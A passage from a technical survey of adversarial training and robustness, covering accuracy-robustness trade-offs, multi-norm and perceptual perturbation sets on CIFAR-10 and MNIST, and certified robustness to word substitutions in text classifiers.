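Each weak feature alone barely predicts the label, but their sum predicts it extremely accurately. If an adversary shifts each weak feature by 0.6, its average changes from 0.3 to −0.3, and the sum predicts the wrong label. The same shift can't change the strong feature's sign.

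Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this. With these numbers, if a classifier's error rate without attack is $e$, its accuracy under attack is at most $19e$. A classifier that is 99% accurate without attack is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack.

The result depends on the adversary's ability to make the weak features look exactly as they would for the other label. Critics doubt that an adversary can do this to images at the usual radii. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard datasets and found them well over twice the usual radius. The perturbation sets of images from different classes therefore don't overlap, and a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues attribute the loss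 of accuracy to training methods that fail to find such a classifier or fail to generalise.

This finding is compatible with the label changes that Bartoldson and colleagues found, because two dataset images can be far apart even though an altered version of one, which isn't in the dataset, looks like the other's class. So the separation of the datasets shows that the trade-off in the example needn't apply to CIFAR-10, but not that 100% robust accuracy is a sensible target.

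Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered data when there is too little training data. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues studied linear regression problems in which the best predictor is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Adding correctly labelled perturbed examples to a limited training set could still raise the error on unaltered data. Extra unlabelled data eliminated this increase.

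Experiments by Wu and colleagues support this explanation. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and varied how much of the training data came from an image generator.

| Share of generated images | Unaltered images | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
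| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

With the perturbation set unchanged, more varied data raised both accuracies by about 17 points. The effect is probably smaller for designs other than vision transformers, which need unusually large amounts of data. Robust networks are also still less accurate on unaltered images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of them right, about four points more than the best robust network.

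### How adversarial training can reduce robustness

With very little data, adversarial training can make a model less robust than ordinary training does. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) prove this for a linear problem in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* and find the same effect on image datasets. The effect occurs with visible perturbations that remove information about the class, such as covering part of the object.

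For example, suppose the first input value is 5 times the label, and thousands of other values are noise. With few training examples, some combination of the noise values will separate the training labels by chance, say with a margin of 10. Training for the largest possible margin then weights the first value and the noise combination in the ratio 5 to 10.

If the adversary can reduce the signal by up to 3, the signal has a size of only 2 during adversarial training. The ratio becomes 2 to 10, and the classifier relies on the noise more than before. On new examples, the noise combination is random, with a standard deviation of 1 before weighting.

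| Training | Signal weight | Noise weight | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 10 | 99% | 84% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 10 | 84% | 66% |

With more training examples, chance combinations of noise separate the labels less well, and the disadvantage of adversarial training shrinks. The calculation also applies only when the adversary targets the signal. On natural images, an adversary limited to a small norm ball spreads its changes over all the pixels, and adversarial training clearly improves robustness in that setting.

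### A different radius for each example

The standard objective uses one radius for every image, although some images are much closer to the decision boundary than others. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), published in 2020, sets a separate radius for each image. If the network classifies an image correctly, MMA searches for the shortest perturbation that causes an error and lowers the loss at the perturbed image, which pushes the boundary away from the original. The radius for that image can then grow during training, up to a limit. MMA trains on misclassified images without perturbing them, since they have no margin to increase.

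On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack, the MMA network has 41.44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%. This comparison shows no large advantage for MMA, but it may be unfair to the method because MMA's network is much narrower.

Researchers disagree about how to train on correctly classified images near the boundary. As Wang and colleagues explain, the methods GAIRAT and MAIL emphasise these images. MMA and another method, HAT, instead reduce the images' perturbations or weight.

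The leaderboard allows some rough comparisons between networks of the same design:

| Method | Network and data | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* | WideResNet-28-10, extra data | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| GAIRAT | WideResNet-28-10, extra data | 89.36% | 59.64% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | PreActResNet-18, 1 million synthetic images | 83.53% | 56.66% |
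| HAT | PreActResNet-18, 1 million synthetic images | 86.86% | 57.09% |

GAIRAT's emphasis on boundary images makes almost no difference, and its model was trained for a slightly smaller radius. HAT gains more than three points of accuracy on unaltered images with about the same robustness, but the gain is only 0.8 points on the larger WideResNet-28-10.

This pattern fits an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that shrinking the perturbations on boundary images barely affects robustness. They counted an image as a boundary image if an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius, could change its predicted class. Using a suitable small perturbation on these images also improved the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

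One explanation is that the network can't become robust at 8/255 on images this close to the boundary, so training on their full perturbations mostly adds noise. This would justify smaller radii for the hardest images, but not for all images.

### The best results at 8/255

Since 2017, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 has risen by about 30 points under AutoAttack.

| Work | Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
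|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Every row uses the same perturbation set. Much of the improvement came from larger networks and from millions of synthetic images made by diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

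In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network ranked first on RobustBench. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer wasn't listed, so its higher figure comes from their own measurement. Another entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to Bartoldson's trained network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. A more suitable attack reduces that to 73.10%, below the original network's score, so MeanSparse appeared more robust only because it made AutoAttack's search harder.

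Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how far larger networks and datasets could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For perfect synthetic data, one of the formulas they fitted to the results is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large they get. Worse synthetic data increases $E$ and changes $B$.

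The formulas were useful at ordinary scales. They implied that the previous record network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%, about a percentage point above the record.

At larger scales, robust accuracy is predicted to level off near 90% even with unlimited data. Reaching the estimated human level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. That is at least a hundred million times the computation used for the study's best network, so the prediction extrapolates far beyond the data.

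The predicted limit agrees with the human accuracy of about 90%, which is suggestive but could be partly a coincidence, because the human accuracy depends on which network the attack targeted. The formulas also describe only one family of networks trained in one way.

Wu and colleagues did slightly better with a different family of networks, but their result is consistent with the prediction that progress takes a lot of compute. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the data. They needed a larger network and 10,000 passes to reach 74.97%.

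Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the diffusion model's internal features as well as the extra training images it generates. They add a loss term that pulls the classifier's features for an adversarial example towards the diffusion model's features for the same image. They report that this consistently improved accuracy for both unaltered and attacked images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

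Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric reason why progress is slow. They start from random noise and change it until a network assigns it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence, then estimate how many independent directions the resulting images vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available directions. By the same measure, the real images of a class vary in about 10.

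If the inputs that a network calls "cat" extend in almost every direction, some of them will lie within a small radius of any given picture of a dog. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions tended to have higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks had far more than real images do. This correlation doesn't show that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust. The 90% confidence threshold also complicates the comparison, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on the test images they get right.

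## What happens when attacks fall outside a single norm ball?

PGD-AT lowers the worst-case loss inside $S$ but gives no guarantee outside it. A network trained on one norm ball is usually somewhat robust in another, but a small rotation can remove nearly all of its robustness. Training on several sets at once helps, though the network then does worse on each set than one trained on that set alone. Some researchers have instead replaced the norm ball with sets that more closely match what people notice in a picture.

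### Networks trained on one ball

Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks from one norm ball and tested them against attacks from three. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if every attack from all three balls fails.

| Trained on | Unaltered images | $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_1$, 12 | All three |
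|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $\ell_2$ | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |

The network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks does almost as well against $\ell_2$ attacks as the network trained on them, but it does poorly against $\ell_1$ attacks. This fits the linear analysis, in which $\ell_\infty$ training tends to produce a few large weights and an $\ell_1$ adversary puts its whole perturbation on the input coordinate with the largest weight.

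Rotations and shifts do more damage. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, let the adversary rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. Their $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network classified about 91% of digits correctly under attacks within its own ball, but 0.2% when the adversary could use either kind of change. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 8.7%. Shifting a white digit by one pixel turns some black pixels white, so the shifted image is far outside an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.3.

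Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others, using larger images from 100 classes of ImageNet. They trained networks against five kinds of attack at many sizes, including elastic warping, which moves parts of the picture slightly in different directions. Training against strong warps improved accuracy against them but reduced it against every other kind of attack. Compared with $\ell_\infty$ training, training in $\ell_2$ balls gave slightly lower accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and higher accuracy against all the others.

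Their follow-up paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), reserves six attacks for testing. These are $\ell_1$ perturbations, elastic warps, changes to the frequencies stored in a JPEG file, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise. A network's score on each attack is its accuracy summed over six attack sizes, as a percentage of the same sum for networks trained against that attack. Radii are for pixel values from 0 to 255.

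| Training | Unaltered images | $\ell_\infty$ score | $\ell_2$ score | Average score on the six reserved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
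| $\ell_2$, radius 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Increasing the $\ell_\infty$ training radius beyond about 4 raises the $\ell_\infty$ score but lowers the score on the reserved attacks. A researcher who tested only with $\ell_\infty$ attacks would therefore pick a network that is less robust to the reserved attacks. Even the best network in the table is only about half as robust to the reserved attacks as networks trained for each of them.

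Regularising the network can improve transfer to attacks outside the training norm ball. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) penalises the network when two perturbed versions of the same image produce very different internal features. Adding this penalty to norm-ball training improved accuracy against warps, JPEG attacks and several others. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, notes that stronger regularisation lowers accuracy on unaltered images. It adds that little theory exists for predicting which other attacks a defence will resist.

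### When robustness to one set rules out another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that two perturbation sets can conflict so badly that no classifier does well on both. They use the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues from the last section, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. In that section's example, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and the 100 weak features each average 0.3 times the label. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary may now shift every feature by up to 0.6, while an $\ell_1$ adversary may shift the features by at most 2 in total.

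| Classifier | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% |

The $\ell_1$ adversary uses its whole budget to flip the strong feature between 1 and −1. The same budget would lower the sum of the weak features, which is about 30, by only 2.

No classifier can avoid this conflict. Suppose the $\ell_\infty$ adversary shifts the weak features of an example with label 1 down by 0.6. They now average −0.3, and the strong feature is still 1 in 95% of cases. Now suppose the $\ell_1$ adversary flips the strong feature of an example with label −1. That example's weak features also average −0.3, and its strong feature is now also 1 in 95% of cases. The two examples have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Accuracy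 averaged over the two attacks therefore can't exceed 50%, which a classifier can reach by always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and small shifts. They arrange the features in a grid and let the adversary move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, where $N$ is 49 for shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. A classifier can resist these shifts by ignoring those positions, but then it depends on the weak features, which the $\ell_\infty$ adversary controls. The average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

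Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that these distributions are much simpler than photographs, so their proofs show only that a conflict is possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether one exists on CIFAR-10 and how large it is.

### Training on a union of sets

With several perturbation sets $S_1,\dots,S_n$, an obvious goal is to resist an adversary who may use any of them. Tramèr and Boneh's "max" strategy runs a separate attack in each set and trains on whichever result has the highest loss. Their "avg" strategy trains on all the results. The two objectives are

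$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The "max" objective is the usual min-max objective with $S$ equal to the union of the sets. If an image has a loss of 3 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 1 under the $\ell_1$ attack, "max" trains only on the $\ell_\infty$ version, and "avg" trains on both, with an average loss of 2. Both strategies need $n$ searches per example.

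These are the results on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 and an $\ell_1$ radius of 7.84:

| Training | Unaltered images | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If the two perturbation sets didn't conflict, one network could match each specialist in its own ball and reach up to 66.2% accuracy on the union. The "max" network falls about five points short of that. Both combined networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the shortfall appears only on new images. This looks more like a failure to generalise than proof that the two kinds of robustness are incompatible on CIFAR-10.

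The "max" network reached 65.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and rotations together, compared with a best possible 71.0%. On MNIST, it reached 83.8%, compared with a best possible 91.4%.

The results were much worse on MNIST with all three norm balls. Separate networks reached 91.1% in the $\ell_\infty$ ball, 71.8% in the $\ell_2$ ball and 78.5% in the $\ell_1$ ball, but the "max" network reached only 52.4% on the union. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of the failure to gradient masking, in which PGD misses a network's remaining errors because the gradients no longer lead to them.

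MNIST networks trained at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 learn to ignore any pixel value below about 0.3. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can't raise them enough to have any effect. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ adversary could raise a few of them to 0.9, but the gradient with respect to a black pixel is zero, so PGD never raises them.

Attacks that don't use gradients reveal gradient masking. Maini and colleagues' $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network had 68.8% accuracy in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 2 under PGD, but 18.2% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final decisions. In the $\ell_1$ ball, its accuracy was 61.8% under PGD and 5.3% under a gradient-free attack. Training with PGD in all three balls doesn't prevent the masking, because ignoring faint pixels lowers the training loss in all of them.

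An adversary could also mix two kinds of change, such as half the allowed rotation with half the allowed $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. For a linear classifier, mixing perturbations from two norm balls gives the adversary no advantage, because the shift in the score is a weighted average of the largest shifts in each ball. This doesn't hold for rotations. Mixing them with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduced the "max" network's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

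### Choosing the norm at every step

The "max" strategy finishes a separate search in each ball before comparing them. Multi steepest descent (MSD), the method of Maini and colleagues, compares the balls at every step of a single search. Starting from a perturbation of zero, it repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. For each norm, take that norm's steepest step and project the result onto that norm's ball.
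3. Keep whichever result has the highest loss, and continue from there.

The perturbation always stays within the union of the balls. Each step uses one gradient for all three norms, so it takes less compute than three separate PGD steps.

The search has limited freedom to switch norms. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, an $\ell_\infty$ step changes each of 3,072 values by 0.003. After two steps in the same direction, the changes total about 18, which exceeds the $\ell_1$ radius of 12, so switching to the $\ell_1$ ball would undo part of the progress. The choice of ball therefore probably depends most on the early steps.

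| Data | Training | Unaltered images | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| | Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| | MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| MNIST | Max | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| | Avg | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| | MSD | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

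The CIFAR-10 radii are the same as in this section's first table, and the MNIST radii are 0.3, 2 and 10. MSD has the best union accuracy on both datasets, but the relative order of "max" and "avg" differs between them. On CIFAR-10, MSD's union accuracy is only one point below its accuracy in the $\ell_\infty$ ball, so almost every image that withstands the $\ell_\infty$ attacks also withstands the others.

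MSD is also easier to tune. On MNIST, about 40% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for MSD gave more than 50% accuracy on the union, while only 10% of the settings for "max" gave more than 40% accuracy. They had to adjust the training radii and stop training early to get reasonable results from the simpler strategies.

MSD's advantage is smaller in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 setting, where MSD scored 63.2% and "max" scored 61.1%. The absolute scores also depend heavily on the attacks used. The same MSD network for MNIST scored 65.2% under attacks similar to Tramèr and Boneh's, and 58.4% under a larger collection of attacks with ten restarts.

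The $\ell_2$ ball adds less to the union than one might expect. When Maini and colleagues left it out of MSD training on MNIST, accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD fell by only 2%. Linear classifiers suggest a reason. For any weights $w$,

$$\sum_i w_i^2\ \le\ \max_i|w_i|\ \sum_i|w_i|$$

For radii $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_\infty$, the inequality implies that the $\ell_2$ adversary can't shift the score further than the stronger of the other two if $\varepsilon_2\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$. With $\varepsilon_1=12$ and $\varepsilon_\infty=8/255$, the limit on $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.61, so a linear classifier that withstands the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ adversaries also withstands the $\ell_2$ adversary at the usual radius of 0.5. On MNIST the limit is 1.73, slightly below the experiment's radius of 2.

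### Learning how much weight each attack deserves

The "max" strategy puts all its weight on one attack per example, which can make training unstable, and "avg" gives every attack the same weight. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, let the adversary choose weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ for $K$ attacks and penalise it for departing from equal weights:

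$$\max_{w,\ \delta_i\in S_i}\ \sum_{i=1}^K w_iL(\theta,x+\delta_i,y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^K\Big(w_i-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

The weights are nonnegative and add to 1. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the weighting becomes the "max" strategy, and as $\gamma$ grows, it approaches "avg". Suppose two attacks produce losses of 2 and 1. With $\gamma=2$, the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With $\gamma=10$, they are 0.55 and 0.45. With $\gamma$ at 1 or below, the stronger attack gets all the weight.

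Training alternates between a gradient step on $\theta$ and several PGD steps on the perturbations and weights together. After each PGD step, the weights also need a projection, similar to the one for the $\ell_1$ ball, so that they sum to 1 again.

The experiments used MNIST, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.2 and an $\ell_2$ radius of 2. Compared with equal weights, learned weights raised accuracy under the stronger of the two attacks from 72.23% to 73.43% on a simple network and from 84.29% to 84.82% on a convolutional one. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues added a term that encourages the attacks to perturb in different directions, accuracy rose further, but learned weights then beat equal weights by only 0.15 points on the simple network and 0.03 on the convolutional one. The weights may be more useful as a diagnostic, since they show which attack is currently hardest for the network.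 For instance, the weight on the $\ell_2$ attack grew as that attack's radius increased.

### More recent multi-norm training

*Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate network for each norm and uses the most confident network's answer. To save memory, small auxiliary networks generate most of the weights. The paper reports better robustness than earlier multi-norm methods, with about 80% fewer parameters than a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

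The limits that Tramèr and Boneh proved for a single model apply to every classifier, including a combination of several networks, so they also apply to the specialised networks that Gong and colleagues present as a way around them. The rule that selects the answer also gives the attacker a new target. An $\ell_1$ perturbation that makes the $\ell_\infty$ specialist confidently wrong can succeed even if the $\ell_1$ specialist is right. Tramèr and Boneh warned that combining two classifiers, each robust to one perturbation type, may produce a system that is robust to neither. A fair test therefore has to attack the whole system, including the selection rule.

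Two papers from 2025 and 2026 show which baselines researchers now use. *Generalist++* (2025), a meta-learning method, is compared with "avg", MSD and two newer methods. One of these, extreme-norm adversarial training, trains only on the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls, relying on the geometry described above. The paper defines "union robustness" as the average of the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ accuracies under AutoAttack, which is more lenient than accuracy on the union. The $\ell_\infty$ network in this section's first table would score 54.0% by this measure, but its accuracy against an adversary who can choose either ball is at most 50.7%.

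*S2O* (2026) keeps the stricter definition. It takes a multi-norm method by Jiang and Singh, adds a regularisation term based on the statistics of the network's weights, and claims the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18. The $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ radii are 2/255, 0.5 and 12 in one setting, and 8/255, 1.5 and 12 in the other. In both, the $\ell_2$ radius is well above $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$, so the $\ell_2$ ball adds a requirement beyond the other two.

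### Sets that are not norm balls in pixel space

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a picture's meaning has changed. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2020) shows a CIFAR-10 ship that an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 32/255 turns into an aeroplane. Shifting the ship sideways by one pixel may change some pixel values by far more than 32/255, yet it is still plainly a ship.

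For most other distances, the projection has no formula, so ordinary PGD doesn't apply. Liang and colleagues use a general-purpose solver that treats the distance limit as a constraint and only requires the distance to have gradients almost everywhere. Each alternative below replaces the projection with something specific to the set.

| Set | What the radius limits | What replaces the projection in pixel space |
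|---|---|---|
| JPEG | The change to each frequency coefficient | Clip the coefficients, then convert back to pixels |
| Elastic warp | How far the warp moves each pixel | Clip the displacements, then smooth them and warp the image |
| Wasserstein ball | The amount of brightness moved times the distance | Solve the projection approximately by repeated rescaling |
| Perceptual ball | The difference between a network's features for the two images | Penalise the excess distance, or project approximately |
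| Learned set | The length of a code given to an image generator | Shorten the code, then generate the image |

For warps, JPEG attacks and learned perturbation sets, projected gradient descent searches over the parameters of a transformation. The allowed parameters form an ordinary norm ball, which is easy to project onto.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter proposed **Wasserstein balls** as perturbation sets in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019). The Wasserstein distance here compares two images instead of two data distributions, with brightness in place of probability. If an image's total brightness is 1, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move 10% of that brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels. Shifting a whole digit by one pixel on a black background gives a distance of 1, which is outside the ball of radius 0.1.

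An ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell to 3% accuracy at a radius of 0.1, and adversarial training raised this to 76%. The 76% measures robustness only to the kind of attack used in training, and it is probably too high. In 2020, Wu, Wang and Yu developed an exact projection and used it to reduce a network's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005, where the older attack had left it at 65.6%.

**Perceptual balls.** Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measure distance by comparing how an image-recognition network responds internally to the two images. If $\varphi(x)$ is the list of its scaled internal responses, the set is

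$$S(x)=\{x':\lVert\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

In the paper's study with human participants, this distance tracked how noticeable a change was. One of the paper's attacks takes PGD-like steps with an approximate projection. Another maximises the loss minus a penalty that applies only when the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$.

The perceptual ball has the best evidence of transfer of the three sets proposed here for training. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their networks against five attacks not used in training, including warps and colour changes. Accuracy against the union of the five was more than twice that of the next best network. A perceptual ball may well contain many of the images those attacks produce, in which case part of the success is robustness inside a larger set. Dense fog or snow would be outside it, because people notice them immediately. *Position* remarks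 that most work on unforeseen attacks has likewise concentrated on changes that people can't see.

**Learned sets.** Some changes, such as different lighting, are easy to photograph but hard to write down as a formula. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (2020), Wong and Kolter train a generator $g$ on pairs of original and altered images. It takes an image and a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, and produces an altered version. The perturbation set is then

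$$S(x)=\{g(x,z):\lVert z\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

PGD changes the generator's input $z$ instead of the pixels, and the projection shortens $z$ when it is too long. Wong and Kolter trained networks that resisted adversarial lighting and adversarial versions of common image corruptions, and that were also more accurate on non-adversarial data. But the adversarial tests searched only the learned perturbation set, so they don't measure how the networks handle lighting that the generator can't produce. The relevance of a robustness claim about a learned set to real lighting therefore depends on how accurate the generator is.

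### Do attackers stay inside any small set?

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to defending against small perturbations, arguing that most defence papers study abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and has no reason to keep the change invisible. A spammer doesn't start from a particular image and can send anything that delivers the message.

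Real attacks seem to support the objection, because the attackers don't have to stay inside a norm ball. Kang and colleagues point to advertisers who alter their images to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts, and to printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition.

The simplest attack of this kind is to look for an unaltered input that the model already gets wrong. The CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, one of the most robust in the last section, misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered test images, so an attacker trying images at random would need about 16 attempts on average. With the best ordinary network, which has an error rate of 0.5%, the attacker would need about 200. Adversarial training therefore makes the model easier to beat for an attacker who can pick any image but can't compute a perturbation.

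The usual reply is that a precise set makes claims testable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, argues that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to disprove or trivially false. Norm balls have served this purpose well. Croce and Hein could show that many published networks were less robust than reported because each paper had stated its norm and radius, and they could not have run the same test on a claim to resist "realistic" changes.

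The reply justifies norm balls as a way to compare training methods, but it doesn't show that a network robust within a norm ball is secure in use. It also doesn't really contradict Gilmer and colleagues, who want researchers to be more precise about what attackers can do. A set of rotations, lighting changes or printable stickers can be as exact as a norm ball. But defining such a set requires knowledge of a particular attacker, and a set that fits one application may be useless for another.

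## How is the set defined when training language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are discrete, so an adversary can't change one by a small amount, as it can a pixel. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a gradient step from one token's embedding almost never ends exactly on another's.

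A small change is also harder to define for text. Shifting every pixel by 8/255 rarely alters what a picture shows, but replacing "good" with "bad" can reverse the meaning of a film review. Researchers have responded by listing the words an adversary may swap in, or by defining a norm ball around the embeddings or around activations deeper in the network.

### Lists of allowed words

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word its own list of replacements. If $A_i$ contains the $i$-th word of a text and its allowed replacements, the set is

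$$S(x)=\{x' : x'_i\in A_i \text{ for every } i\}$$

Each word has a list of at most eight allowed substitutes, which are its neighbours in a space of word vectors that keeps antonyms apart. The adversary may replace every word at once, so the median film review in the IMDB dataset has $10^{31}$ allowed versions.

A model could ignore all these changes if it treated neighbouring words as identical. Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours would then merge 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

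*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes finding the worst version of a text as a hard combinatorial problem. Jia and colleagues avoid the search by computing an upper limit on the worst-case loss. For each word, they find the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all its allowed replacements. From these boxes, they compute the range of values that each layer can produce, and then the range of the loss. Training minimizes a weighted average of the ordinary loss and this upper limit.

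The upper limit can be too high, because a box contains points that match no word. Suppose the two allowed words have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next layer adds the two numbers. Both words give 1, but the box includes (1, 1), so the upper limit is 2. PGD's estimate of the maximum can instead be too low.

The table shows the results for a convolutional network on IMDB. The attack searches for harmful combinations of replacements. The last column gives the share of reviews for which the computed limits prove that no combination causes an error.

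| Training | Accuracy under attack | Provably correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random replacements added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With the upper limit | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The robust accuracy of the last network must therefore lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, a much more precise estimate than PGD can give. But accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and training took two to four times as long. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) later obtained guarantees for BERT, a much larger language model, by combining its predictions over many random word replacements.

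These guarantees cover only the listed replacements. An adversary who adds a sentence or rewrites the whole text is outside the set.

### Balls around token embeddings

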